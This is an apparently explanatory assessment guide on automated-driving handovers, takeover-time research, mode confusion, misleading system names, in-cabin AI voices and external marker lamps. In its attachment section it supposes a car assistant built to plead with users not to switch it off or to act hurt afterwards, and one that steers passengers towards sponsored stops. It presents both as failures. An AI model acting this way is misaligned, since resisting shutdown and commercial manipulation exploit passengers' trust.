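The car must check continuously that the user is in the seat, belted and available. It may count the user as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control. If the signs stop, the car gives a warning and must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

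The request combines a visual signal with sound or vibration and must become more intense within four seconds. If nobody responds, the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request (the transition period) before it begins its stopping manoeuvre, unless a severe failure forces it to act sooner. For someone who has just fallen asleep, the three intervals add up to about 55 seconds before the car begins to stop.

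The table follows an invented user who is reading on a phone at 130 km/h, and the same car when nobody responds.

| Time after request | Distance covered | User who responds | Car if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Hears the signal | Keeps driving |
| 1 s | 36 m | Looks up at the road | Keeps driving |
| 2.5 s | 90 m | Has put the phone down and holds the wheel | Keeps driving |
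| 3 s | 108 m | Steers, and the system switches off | Keeps driving |
| 4 s | 144 m | Checks the mirrors | Has made its warning more intense |
| 10 s | 361 m | May still be working out what the traffic is doing | May begin to brake |
| 19 s | 524 m | May still be steering unevenly | Stands still, after braking at 4 m/s² |

### Touching the controls and driving well

Researchers usually define takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the user's first steering, braking or button press. Many studies count a steering angle of two degrees, or a brake pedal pressed a tenth of the way down, as a response. A startled person can reach either threshold without knowing whether the next lane is free.

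Drivers take much longer to drive well again than to take back control. Natasha Merat and colleagues, in *Transition to manual* (2014), found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after automation ended. Some of the quickest takeovers are also among the worst. In several experiments, people who had little time or a demanding task sometimes responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering harshly.

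A test of takeover quality can record the shortest time to collision, the hardest braking and swerving, and whether the user checked a mirror before changing lanes. It should also include a hazard that only an aware driver would handle correctly, such as a motorcycle in the lane that looks like the escape route. A user who responds in two seconds but swerves into the motorcycle has failed, even though the fast response would improve the average takeover time.

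### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of takeover times. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times, each for one group under one condition. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

The fitted model separates the factors by having each one multiply the expected takeover time. The baseline is a Level 3 user who is doing a visual task with empty hands, hears an urgent request to take over, and has no other traffic to consider.

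| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Device held in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency, for example 8 to 15 seconds to a collision | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency, for example no foreseeable collision | 3.43 s |

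The effects multiply, so a handheld device (a factor of 1.26) and surrounding traffic (1.20) together raise the baseline to about 3.25 seconds. Experiments that compared the two conditions directly found a larger delay for handheld devices, 1.33 seconds on average. One reason is that moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cars should not permit handheld tasks where a request could be urgent.

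Drivers take over more slowly when a request is less urgent, because they use the extra time to check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they steer. A manufacturer could therefore shorten its average takeover time by issuing requests later, which would make the car more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a low average as a design target.

Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared groups averaging 20 and 70 years old. Older people may compensate by taking over promptly or by getting less absorbed in what they are doing. The result provides little evidence about people over 80, whom Zhang and colleagues want future studies to include.

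The average takeover times make handovers look better than a new owner's first one would be, for two reasons. People responded about a second faster the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same participants under several conditions. Participants who never responded also have no takeover time, so the averages exclude them.

More recent work on Level 2 doesn't fill these gaps. Wang and Zhou (2026) studied 16,446 takeovers, and Lee and colleagues (2026) studied hazards in a simulator. Drivers in both studies were supposed to be watching the road, so their reaction times can't be used to predict how quickly someone answering e-mail would react.

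### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Among the rest, the realism of the simulator made no significant difference to takeover times. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that takeover times in any of the simulators match those on the road. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect probably carries over to real driving, but its size in seconds may not.

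Simulator studies could overestimate or underestimate how long drivers take to respond. Participants may feel less need to hurry because nobody can get hurt. But they are also rested, know that the experiment is about automated driving and expect something to happen within the hour, unlike an owner in the third month of an uneventful commute. Simulators are therefore good for comparing two designs of the takeover request, but a claim such as "99% of users respond within eight seconds" needs evidence from real cars.

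Level 3 cars can supply some of this data after sale because they can log their takeover requests, including those that nobody answered. In Level 2 driving, a missed intervention goes unrecorded unless there is a crash. An assessor should ask for the full distribution of responses, including failures, broken down by speed and by what the user was doing.

### A time budget at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. If its sensors can reliably recognise a stationary lorry only within 200 metres, the car will reach the lorry about five and a half seconds after detecting it. It therefore cannot give the driver ten seconds' notice of hazards it has to detect with its own sensors.

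Suppose the car issued a request anyway and waited. In the studies where people held a device, the average takeover time was 3.6 seconds. By then the car would have travelled 130 of its 200 metres, and stopping in the remaining 70 would require a deceleration of 9.3 m/s², about the limit of good tyres on a dry road. If the car brakes by itself as soon as it detects the lorry, a moderate 5 m/s² stops it in 130 metres. The software should therefore handle sudden obstacles, and a safety case that relies on the user for them should fail.

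Ten seconds' warning suits limits that the car can foresee. For example, a map can show the end of the permitted motorway two kilometres ahead, which gives 55 seconds' notice. Heavy rain or a failing sensor falls between foreseeable and sudden limits, because the car may be able to continue for a while at lower speed.

Even for foreseeable limits, the time budget has to cover slow users. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times grows with their average (a correlation of 0.82). Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with an average of 3.6 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds.

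| Share of users who have responded | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.4 s | 267 m |
| 99% | 10.5 s | 380 m |
| 99.9% | 15.6 s | 564 m |

About 13 users in 1,000 would still not have touched the controls after ten seconds. If the user at the 99th percentile then needs another five seconds to understand the traffic, the time budget rises to 15.5 seconds, during which the car travels 560 metres. In practice, the slowest users may take even longer. In a simulator study without any emergency, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

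Two earlier reviews had suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over and that ten seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe figure, because crashes come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, which averages don't describe. That seems right, since no transition period is long enough for everybody. The car's own fallback therefore has to work for drivers who don't respond.

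### What the 2026 rules require

The UN requirements adopted in June 2026 take the form of Global Technical Regulation 26 and draft Regulation 185, under separate treaties. Regulation 157 continues alongside them, and GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* lists it among the rules that governments are adjusting to fit the new ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests. An assessor may therefore have to judge a handover on the manufacturer's own argument.

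Under the new texts, the car must establish that the user is "suitably engaged". The criteria include touching the steering wheel and looking at "the driving task relevant area". According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, guidance that the drafting group accepted in spring 2026 divides this area into the windscreen, the side windows, three mirrors and the instrument display. Under this guidance, a look at one zone may be enough, depending on the feature and the situation. Regulation 171 does not let a Level 2 car count the dashboard as a relevant area. A Level 3 user, however, might count as engaged while holding the wheel and reading the speedometer, at the moment when awareness of the road matters most. Testers should try this and see whether the car hands over control.

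Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC want to tighten the check with proposals from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The user would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. The user's gaze could be directed to several relevant areas instead of a single one. The car would suspend films and other entertainment that it allows only during automated driving. If the user still wasn't engaged when time ran out, the car would end a handover it had started and bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. An early notice to get ready would not count as the start of the procedure. These proposals are not law. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its compiler describes as not authoritative, reports a proposed timetable with first draft amendments by January 2028 and the last by January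 2029.

Under an April 2026 proposal from the European Commission, test users should reflect the people expected to use the car, not just engineers. The proposal also encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated their number of participants. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of users fail a handover, a manufacturer needs to test 299 first-time users without a single failure. To show that fewer than one in a thousand fail, it needs almost 3,000.

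China has gone further on the fallback with its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, published on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Level 3 cars must monitor whether the user is ready and able to take over. If the user doesn't take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it must also switch on its hazard lights, let the user intervene, and keep the automation off until someone restarts the car.

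### Testing override

A user may also take over without a request, so the car has to distinguish a deliberate movement from an accidental knock. Regulation 157 requires a steering threshold that prevents unintentional override, and it lets the user override by braking harder than the system does. If the steering threshold is too low, a laptop resting against the wheel could switch off the automation while the user is reading, but if it is too high, someone with weak arms may be unable to steer away from danger.

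Tests should cover both failed attempts to take control and accidental disengagement. For deliberate override, testers can measure how much force the user must apply to the steering wheel rim and for how long, in both directions and at several speeds, and then have people with limited strength try it. For accidental disengagement, they can bump the wheel with a knee, catch it with a bag strap, sneeze with one hand on it, and have a child reach over from the passenger seat. After each accidental input, the car should either keep driving itself or make it unmistakable that the automation has disengaged.

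The remaining test is whether the system yields fully. Testers can measure any steering force that the motor still applies after the driver has taken over. This will become harder if the October proposals succeed, because the car would then reduce its control gradually and could increase it again if the vehicle's response became unsafe. That could save a drowsy user who pulls the wheel too far. But if a user swerves around a motorcyclist whom the software has not detected, as in George and colleagues' simulator experiment, the software would treat the swerve as a mistake and might steer back. Testers should run this scenario on a closed track with a soft target for any car with such a function, and the driver's steering should override the car's.

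### What training can achieve

Training (CR1.8) is easiest to enforce for test operators, because an employer can require regular practice and suspend those who do badly. Private owners usually get a manual and perhaps a talk from the dealer. China's standard obliges manufacturers to disclose the system's limits and the user's responsibilities through dashboards, websites and other channels, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Disclosure is useful, but instructions did little to help the drivers on the Swedish test track. Fernández Llorca and Gómez expect oversight to need new skills, some learnt before using the system and some through use.

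Practice has better support. The one-second gain at the second takeover is among the larger effects that Zhang and colleagues found, and they recommend preparing and training drivers over inventing new kinds of alert. But the gain comes from repeated takeovers within an experiment, so it may reflect expectation as much as skill, and it doesn't show how much drivers retain after six months. Winfred Arthur and colleagues' 1998 review of skill decay in other fields found a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Takeover skills could fade more slowly because they build on ordinary driving, or faster because a good Level 3 car seldom requires a takeover.

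A manufacturer that relies on training should measure how well people retain it. It can train one large group, divide it randomly into three, and test one group after a week, another after a month and the last after six months. Testing the same people three times would not work, because each test is also practice. The training should cover the order of actions (put the phone down, look ahead, check the mirrors, then steer) and the less obvious requests to take over. For example, draft UN guidance would let a Level 3 car respond to a police officer's instructions by handing control to the user, who would then have to take over while working out what the officer wants.

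Software updates can make drivers' earlier training wrong. In 2025 Mercedes-Benz raised the top speed of Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, from 60 to 95 km/h in Germany. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 264 metres at 95 km/h. An update that turns a Level 2 function into Level 3 changes more, because drivers no longer have to supervise the driving constantly. Any update that changes the speed, the permitted activities or the reasons for a takeover request should trigger new handover tests, and the owner should have to complete a short practice before using the new function.

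### Whether to skip Level 3

Few private buyers have Level 3 cars. Honda leased 100 cars with a traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with the 7 Series in 2024. In December 2025, China gave its first conditional Level 3 approvals to one Changan model and one Arcfox model, for limited pilots on designated roads. Manufacturers can drop Level 3 from one model year to the next, so only the approval certificate of the particular car reliably shows what it may do.

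Some companies decided early on that Level 3 was a mistake. In 2013, Google tested a system on its own employees and found them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at motorway speed, as the head of its successor company Waymo later recounted. Google gave up on handovers and developed cars that need no driver. The argument against Level 3 is that it encourages people to disengage and then depends on them when the software has trouble. The news site iChongqing reports that users of the Level 3 cars deployed in China must resume driving "immediately" on request, which is very demanding for someone who was allowed to look away.

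Manufacturers reply that Level 3 gives people time for other things, makes the system responsible for driving while it is active, and lets engineers gain experience on the easiest roads first. Regulators respond with longer notice and a compulsory fallback. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) notes that the fallback in the February draft brings Level 3 closer to Level 4. In their 2022 report on automated vehicles, the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland recommended that a self-driving car should not rely on its user to react to anything except a clear and timely request. This would rule out the half-watching that Fernández Llorca and Gómez think Level 3 requires in practice.

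The case for skipping the level is strong for cars that need a human to take over within seconds to avoid a crash, but much weaker for cars that can end the trip safely by themselves and hand over only so that the trip can continue. Two sets of trials show which kind a car is. In the first, the user ignores every type of takeover request, at every permitted speed, and the testers examine where and how the car stops. In the second, the user takes over as badly as a person woken from sleep might, with one hand and without looking, and the testers check whether the car gives up control.

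## Checking whether people know who or what is driving

Handover tests check whether people can take control, but people also need to know whether they already have it. CR1.2 covers the broader question of whether someone could be unsure if they are dealing with a human or a machine. Fernández Llorca and Gómez thought this confusion could arise in vehicles only through teleoperated driving, in which a remote person steers and brakes.

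CR1.2 applies even when there is no remote driver. A driver can lose track of whether she or the software is steering. A taxi passenger can hear a voice and not know whether a person is speaking, and a pedestrian may not realize that the man in the driver's seat isn't driving. ALTAI's follow-up questions under CR1.1 also cover confusion about whether a decision came from an algorithm, so a driver's mistake about who is steering belongs in the file even if the assessor reads CR1.2 narrowly.

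### Drivers who mistake the mode

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defines a mode as a state in which a system has a given set of behaviours, goals and priorities. The same control can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion is a driver's mistaken belief about which functions are active or who is responsible for driving.

In the best-known example, from aviation, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots probably wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and dialled in 33 while the autopilot was in another mode, where 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. The two settings shared a knob and looked much alike on the display.

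The word "on" can also be misleading in driver assistance systems. UNECE's UN Regulation 171 divides the "on" mode into active mode, in which the system assists the driver, and stand-by mode, in which it produces no control output. A system in stand-by is either passive, when conditions are suitable for it to operate, or inactive, when they are not. A driver who correctly remembers switching the system on may therefore not realise that it is in stand-by and that nobody is steering the car.

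The system can also stop steering but keep controlling speed, for example if the lane markings fade. This takes the car from Level 2 to Level 1. The car still slows down for traffic, so the assistance seems to be working.

Most cars use small icons to show changes in what the automated system is doing. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes E-Class. Half of them first had a short introduction to the icons. Nearly everyone could tell when the cruise control had changed speed or detected a car ahead. Most people in both groups struggled when the system had not detected a vehicle ahead because it was still out of range. Most of the untrained volunteers had trouble recognising that the lane centring was inactive. Many of the trained volunteers noticed,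 but often couldn't say why it had stopped.

Real drivers would probably notice less than these volunteers, who had nothing to do except watch a video. The design also made the task harder than necessary, because the steering icon was green when the car was steering and grey when it wasn't. About one man in twelve has a form of colour blindness that can make these colours hard to tell apart.

A driver's own actions can also change the mode. When the driver nudges the wheel within the lane, some systems keep steering and others switch off. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, most drivers believe their car shares the steering, whether or not it does. A driver who wrongly believes this could steer round a pothole, unknowingly switch off the lane centring and let go of the wheel again.

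*Joint Activity Design Heuristics* recommends that displays show the current mode, how the system works in that mode, what it is trying to do, and when it will change to another mode. An assessor can test whether drivers know these things by stopping a simulator without warning, blanking the screens and asking about each item. The assessor should do this during stand-by, when the system has lost only steering, and in the seconds after the driver nudges the wheel. The driver should also be asked who is responsible at that moment. George and colleagues note that partial automation can weaken drivers' sense of responsibility even though the law still holds them to account, so a driver may know exactly what the car is doing but be wrong about who has to monitor it.

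It is harder to tell who or what is driving in a rental car or second car, because each manufacturer uses its own icons and sounds. UNECE suggests standardising the displays, messages and override methods of driver assistance systems, so that a driver who has learnt one system could safely use another. Until such a standard exists, display tests should include at least some people who are used to a competitor's car.

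### Names that promise too much

Many people learn a system's name before they see its display. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) analysed a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. The interviewers named two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five, and asked which activities would be safe while each was running. They did not mention the car brand or what the system could do.

Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). Six percent thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot, and 3% with the others. About 800 people judged each name, so the sampling error is roughly 3.5 points either way, too small to explain the 15-point gap.

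It is less clear that the word "Autopilot" caused the gap, because by 2018 it had been in the news for years and respondents may have been answering from what they had heard about Teslas. Few had driven a car with such a system, so the survey measured initial expectations rather than how owners behave. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not require hands on the wheel, so the people who thought hands-off driving was safe with it were closer to the truth than the majority. A test of names should therefore count when people underestimate a system as well as when they overestimate it.

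Systems with the same name can give people different duties. The driver of the E-Class that IIHS tested had to watch the road while "Drive Pilot" was on, but the later Level 3 system of the same name lets the user look away. Someone who switches between the two cars has reason to be confused.

From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then and still cannot, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). After a five-day hearing in July 2025, a California administrative law judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the findings, but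 permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then kept its licences by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, as the California DMV confirmed on 17 February in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla also asked the state's Superior Court to overturn the ruling (case 26STCP00629), according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Anyone citing the ruling should check the status of that case first.

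Buyers have had less success. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on its website. The decision concerns whether the buyers could sue together, so it doesn't show that the product names are acceptable. Because people may have seen different claims, assessors should record which advertisements, web pages and sales talks each test participant has come across.

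Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences, which the government set out in its consultation *Automated vehicles*. The first is using a protected term to promote a vehicle that the state has not authorised or listed as self-driving. The second is publishing marketing likely to make end users think that such a vehicle can drive itself without a human monitoring or controlling it. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* lists the protected terms, which apply from 7 January 2027: "automated", "autonomous", "driverless", "self-driving", "drive itself" and three close variants. "Robotaxi" and "AI driver" fall under the second, general offence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles*.

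The two approaches can give opposite results for the same product. "Autopilot" is not on the British list, so a prosecutor would have to show that it was likely to confuse. California accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but the name contains a term protected in Britain, and it is unclear whether adding "Supervised" makes it lawful there. UNECE also advises against marketing terms that national authorities have deemed misleading, but only in the introduction to Regulation 171, and California is not a national authority.

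### Voices in the cabin

A voice in a driverless taxi may come from a recording, conversational software or a member of staff in a distant office. In December 2024 a passenger, Mike Johns, was stuck in a Waymo taxi that kept circling a car park in Arizona while a support agent talked to him over the loudspeaker. He told CBS News that he did not know whether the agent was human or AI. The car was driving itself the whole time, so this confusion can arise even when nobody is driving remotely.

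Passengers in trouble need to know whether they are talking to software or a person. Software may express sympathy but be unable to do anything, while a person may be able to advise the car or call an ambulance. The difference also matters for privacy, because people speak more freely when they think nobody is listening.

Passengers may also confuse the software that talks to them with the software that drives, which is usually separate. In December 2025, TechCrunch reported that a researcher had found instructions for an unreleased assistant, based on Google's Gemini model, in the code of Waymo's app. The instructions were for the assistant to distinguish itself from the driving system. If a passenger asked how it saw the road, it was to answer that "the Waymo Driver" used sensors, and not to speak as if it were driving. This is good practice, because a passenger who thinks the assistant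 is driving may tell it to stop and assume that the car has received the command.

Updates also change what an assistant can do to the car. When Tesla added the chatbot Grok to its cars in July 2025, it said in the release notes that Grok could not issue commands to the car. By the end of the year, an update let Grok set navigation destinations. Any owner or assessment still relying on the original restriction was then wrong about what Grok could do.

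A tester can find out what an assistant says about itself by interviewing it. Five questions cover most of what the tester needs to ask: Are you a person? Are you driving? Can you stop the car? Who can hear me? Can you get me a human? Conversational software varies its answers, so the tester should ask each question many times, in different words and languages, over road noise, and in the voice of a frightened passenger or a child. Sixty trials without a false answer show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of answers to that kind of question are false. The tester should then interview remote staff in the same way, because a human agent who reads from a script in a flat voice can mislead passengers as much as a friendly machine can.

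Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. The requirement does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. A carmaker could plausibly invoke this exception for a dashboard voice that answers to a product name. The exception would be harder to invoke in a taxi, where the voice from the same loudspeaker is sometimes software and sometimes a member of staff.

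The Act's exemption for vehicles probably doesn't cover an assistant that finds restaurants either. The exemption applies to high-risk systems, which in a car are mainly safety components, and such an assistant isn't one. But an assistant that also delivers takeover requests might count as a safety component and so be exempt from the duty to disclose.

Article 50 has two gaps that an assessor should cover anyway. A notice during set-up reaches the owner but not the children in the back or the next person to rent the car. The article also doesn't require humans to disclose that they are human. A short announcement at every change of speaker ("You are now talking to Maria, a member of staff") would address both gaps.

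### Social contact and attachment

CR1.5 covers systems that simulate social contact, and CR1.6 covers attachment, addiction and manipulation. Both apply to any car with a name and a voice.

People can trust a car's driving more when the car seems human. In *The mind in the machine* (2014), Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some had a comparable self-driving car with a woman's voice and the name Iris. People trusted Iris more than the nameless version, although it drove no better. They also blamed it less after a staged crash that was another driver's fault. In a Level 2 car, a pleasant voice could therefore add to overreliance by raising trust without any improvement in the software. A tester can check for this by running the same drive with the voice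 on and off.

Talking with the car's assistant can also distract the driver. A driver absorbed in conversation may keep her eyes on the road and her hands on the wheel, so driver monitoring would probably miss the distraction. It would be sensible for the assistant to stop talking when traffic gets difficult, as many human passengers do.

There is little evidence on attachment to car assistants in particular. ALTAI asks what measures the developer has taken in case users become disproportionately attached, and an assessor can examine those measures without knowing how common such attachment is. The manufacturer should be able to report how many people have long conversations with the assistant that are unrelated to the trip, how many of them are children, and what happens when an update changes the assistant's personality. An assistant designed to plead with users not to switch it off, or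 to act hurt afterwards, fails CR1.6.

Manipulation in a car is more likely to be commercial than emotional. The assistant has information on where the passenger is, whether she is hungry and how long she will be in the car, and it may earn money by suggesting a detour. An assessor can request the same trip repeatedly with and without a sponsored stop nearby and compare the routes. The AI Act has banned manipulative techniques and the exploitation of children's vulnerability since February 2025, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Steadily steering passengers towards one brand of coffee would hardly meet that threshold, so the assessment criterion has to cover such cases.

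### What cars show to people outside

On the street, a *marker lamp*, which shows that an automated driving system is in control, is easily confused with an *external display*, which shows what the vehicle is about to do, such as stop for a pedestrian. Fernández Llorca and Gómez list text on screens, coloured lights, laser projections on the road, sounds, and messages to phones and watches. Pavlo Bazilinskyy and colleagues counted 22 industry designs in 2019, including a smile on the front bumper.

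Displays of what a car intends to do carry risks that a lamp showing only who is driving does not. They can be wrong about the future, as when a sign reads "walk" but a lorry is coming in the next lane. They can be ambiguous, since a green light might mean that the pedestrian can go or that the car is about to. They also address everyone in view, so two pedestrians on opposite kerbs may both act on a message that is right for only one of them.

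The idea of such a lamp goes back to the early American rules on automated cars. The "Bresbulb" was named after Bruce Breslow, then Nevada's director of motor vehicles, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. SAE International later chose turquoise in its recommended practice J3134, a colour that does not clash with brake lights, indicators, traffic signals or emergency vehicles. A UN road safety forum recommends that Level 4 and 5 systems communicate their status and intention to other road users. However, the binding UN requirements of June 2026 don't cover external displays, which the drafting group has listed as future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

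The rules on the lamps differ widely, and so does what a lit lamp means.

| Place | Position in December 2026 | Who is driving when the lamp is lit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal draft would allow cyan lamps as an option | Software, with nobody in the car required to watch the road |
| China | Ministry has told carmakers to stop fitting them | Usually a human with driver assistance |
| Germany | Mercedes has permission to test them | Software |
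| Japan | No ban on the same colour on ordinary cars | Possibly anyone |
| UN (1958 Agreement) | Draft regulation under discussion | Software |

China's turquoise lamps show how a label can create the confusion it should prevent. Li Auto introduced them in 2022 and most Chinese brands followed, according to Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026). But China gave its first Level 3 approvals only in December 2025. Until then, the lamps on private cars could only indicate Level 2, so pedestrians who took turquoise to mean "driverless" were nearly always wrong.

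The ministry stopped the lamps because the national lighting standard permits only white, yellow, amber and red. Road users had also complained that some lamps were too bright or at eye level. Hundreds of thousands of cars already have the lamps, and Sixth Tone reports that on many cars they share a housing with the indicators, so a turn signal can glow blue.

The US draft, which NHTSA announced on 23 October 2026 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026), avoids the Chinese problem. The lamps would light only while the system drives and no human has to monitor the road, which excludes Level 2. According to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, equipped cars would have four to eight steady lamps, at least 15 inches above the ground, that switch on and off together. People could learn that turquoise lamps mean software is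 driving, but because the lamps are optional, a car without them could also be driverless.

Japan's rules don't stop an ordinary car from carrying blue-green lamps, so *Effects of Luminous Intensity and Modulation on Nighttime Perception* examined whether varying the brightness could distinguish the lamps on automated cars. Varying the brightness would not comply with the American draft, which requires a steady light. Germany is running trials of the lamps, and Mercedes was the first company allowed to conduct them, according to Interia Motoryzacja's *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie*.

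### Studies with a hidden driver

To learn how people react to driverless cars before there were many to study, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford hid a driver inside a car seat costume. *Ghost driver* (2016) describes the 67 encounters they recorded at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, yet most crossed without difficulty. They hesitated when the car edged into the crosswalk as they were about to step out.

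In a Dutch experiment, Ana Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018) put a fake driver, who sometimes read a newspaper, behind the wheel while the person in the passenger seat drove with a joystick. On some runs the car carried "self-driving" signs. As the car approached on a closed road, twenty-four people indicated when they would no longer dare to cross. Neither the car's distance at that moment nor their reported stress differed measurably between the conditions, though most people said afterwards that the car's appearance had influenced them. Only about half had believed the car ever drove itself.

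Jamy Li and colleagues (2020) used the seat costume in the Netherlands and found that pedestrians did behave differently towards the car. Groups looked at it for longer than people on their own did, whereas groups looked at a normal car for less time than people on their own. In a second study, which used online videos, only noticing the empty seat predicted whether viewers believed the car was autonomous.

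These studies suggest that pedestrians attend mainly to how a car moves and often don't check who is in it. That is reassuring about their ability to cross the road, but it weakens the case for marker lamps as an aid to crossing. The samples are small, though, and a Dutch test with 24 people could easily miss a modest effect. The cars were also driven by careful humans, so the studies didn't test how pedestrians respond to the odder behaviour of real driving software, such as braking for a plastic bag.

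The method relies on people mistaking a hidden human driver for a machine. Bystanders can't consent beforehand, so researchers should at least tell them afterwards and let them withdraw their video. Researchers should also make sure the hidden driver can see the road well enough for ordinary driving.

### The argument over labels

Surveys in China and Britain suggest that most people want to be able to tell when a vehicle is driving itself. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a survey of 4,865 people in 26 Chinese provinces, in which 83.6% supported marker lamps on automated vehicles. Respondents preferred dedicated lamps to other methods and cared most about seeing them from behind, but only 26.1% would accept a higher price. The summary does not include the survey's sponsor, and the agenda of the UN task force on vehicle signalling, which was due to discuss the survey on 26 November 2026, lists it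 only as a questionnaire from China. In Britain, Jack Stilgoe of University College London reported in 2022 that 87% of about 4,800 people thought it must be clear to others when a vehicle is driving itself, compared with 44% of a smaller group of experts.

The Chinese survey had so many respondents that its sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. The doubts are about how the organisers recruited respondents and worded the questions, and who paid. A preference for lamps is also not evidence that lamps prevent crashes. The same survey gives some reason for worry, because 72.3% of pedestrians hesitated on seeing an automated vehicle, 78.1% of cyclists would slow down and 64.0% of drivers would change lanes to keep away. Such caution may be safer for the individual. But if a lamp makes about two in three drivers change lanes, it adds manoeuvres to busy roads, and a pedestrian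 who hesitates halfway across is not obviously safer.

There are better arguments for the lamps than their popularity. A police officer who sees someone watching a film at the wheel needs to know whether the car is driving itself, because at Level 3 this may not be an offence. Pedestrians should know when it is pointless to seek eye contact with the person in the driver's seat. Stilgoe also argues that people sharing a street with a new technology have a right to know that they are part of the trial.

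The main objection to labelling cars is that other people will take advantage of them. In 2016 Volvo planned to leave its self-driving cars in London unmarked for this reason, although its engineer Erik Coelingh admitted that he didn't know how others would react. Fernández Llorca and Gómez pointed out that a pedestrian who is sure the car will stop has less reason to wait. According to Sixth Tone, the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute said in July 2026 that other drivers are more likely to cut in front of cars with blue lights or follow them closely. The lights may not be the cause, since assisted cars tend to leave a large gap in front, which encourages others to cut in.

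Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of labelling a car as automated. Tanja Fuest and colleagues (2020) had 40 people drive on a simulated motorway with automated cars that kept strictly to the rules and were sometimes marked as automated. The marking made no difference to following distance, lane changes or annoyance. The researchers suggest that people could recognise the unmarked cars by their strict driving. In a Dutch field test by Shubham Soni and colleagues (2022), 18 drivers met a car that they could recognise as automated. They pulled out into smaller gaps in front of it than in front of a human-driven car, and moved back in more closely after overtaking. They left even less space when given favourable information about the car's behaviour.

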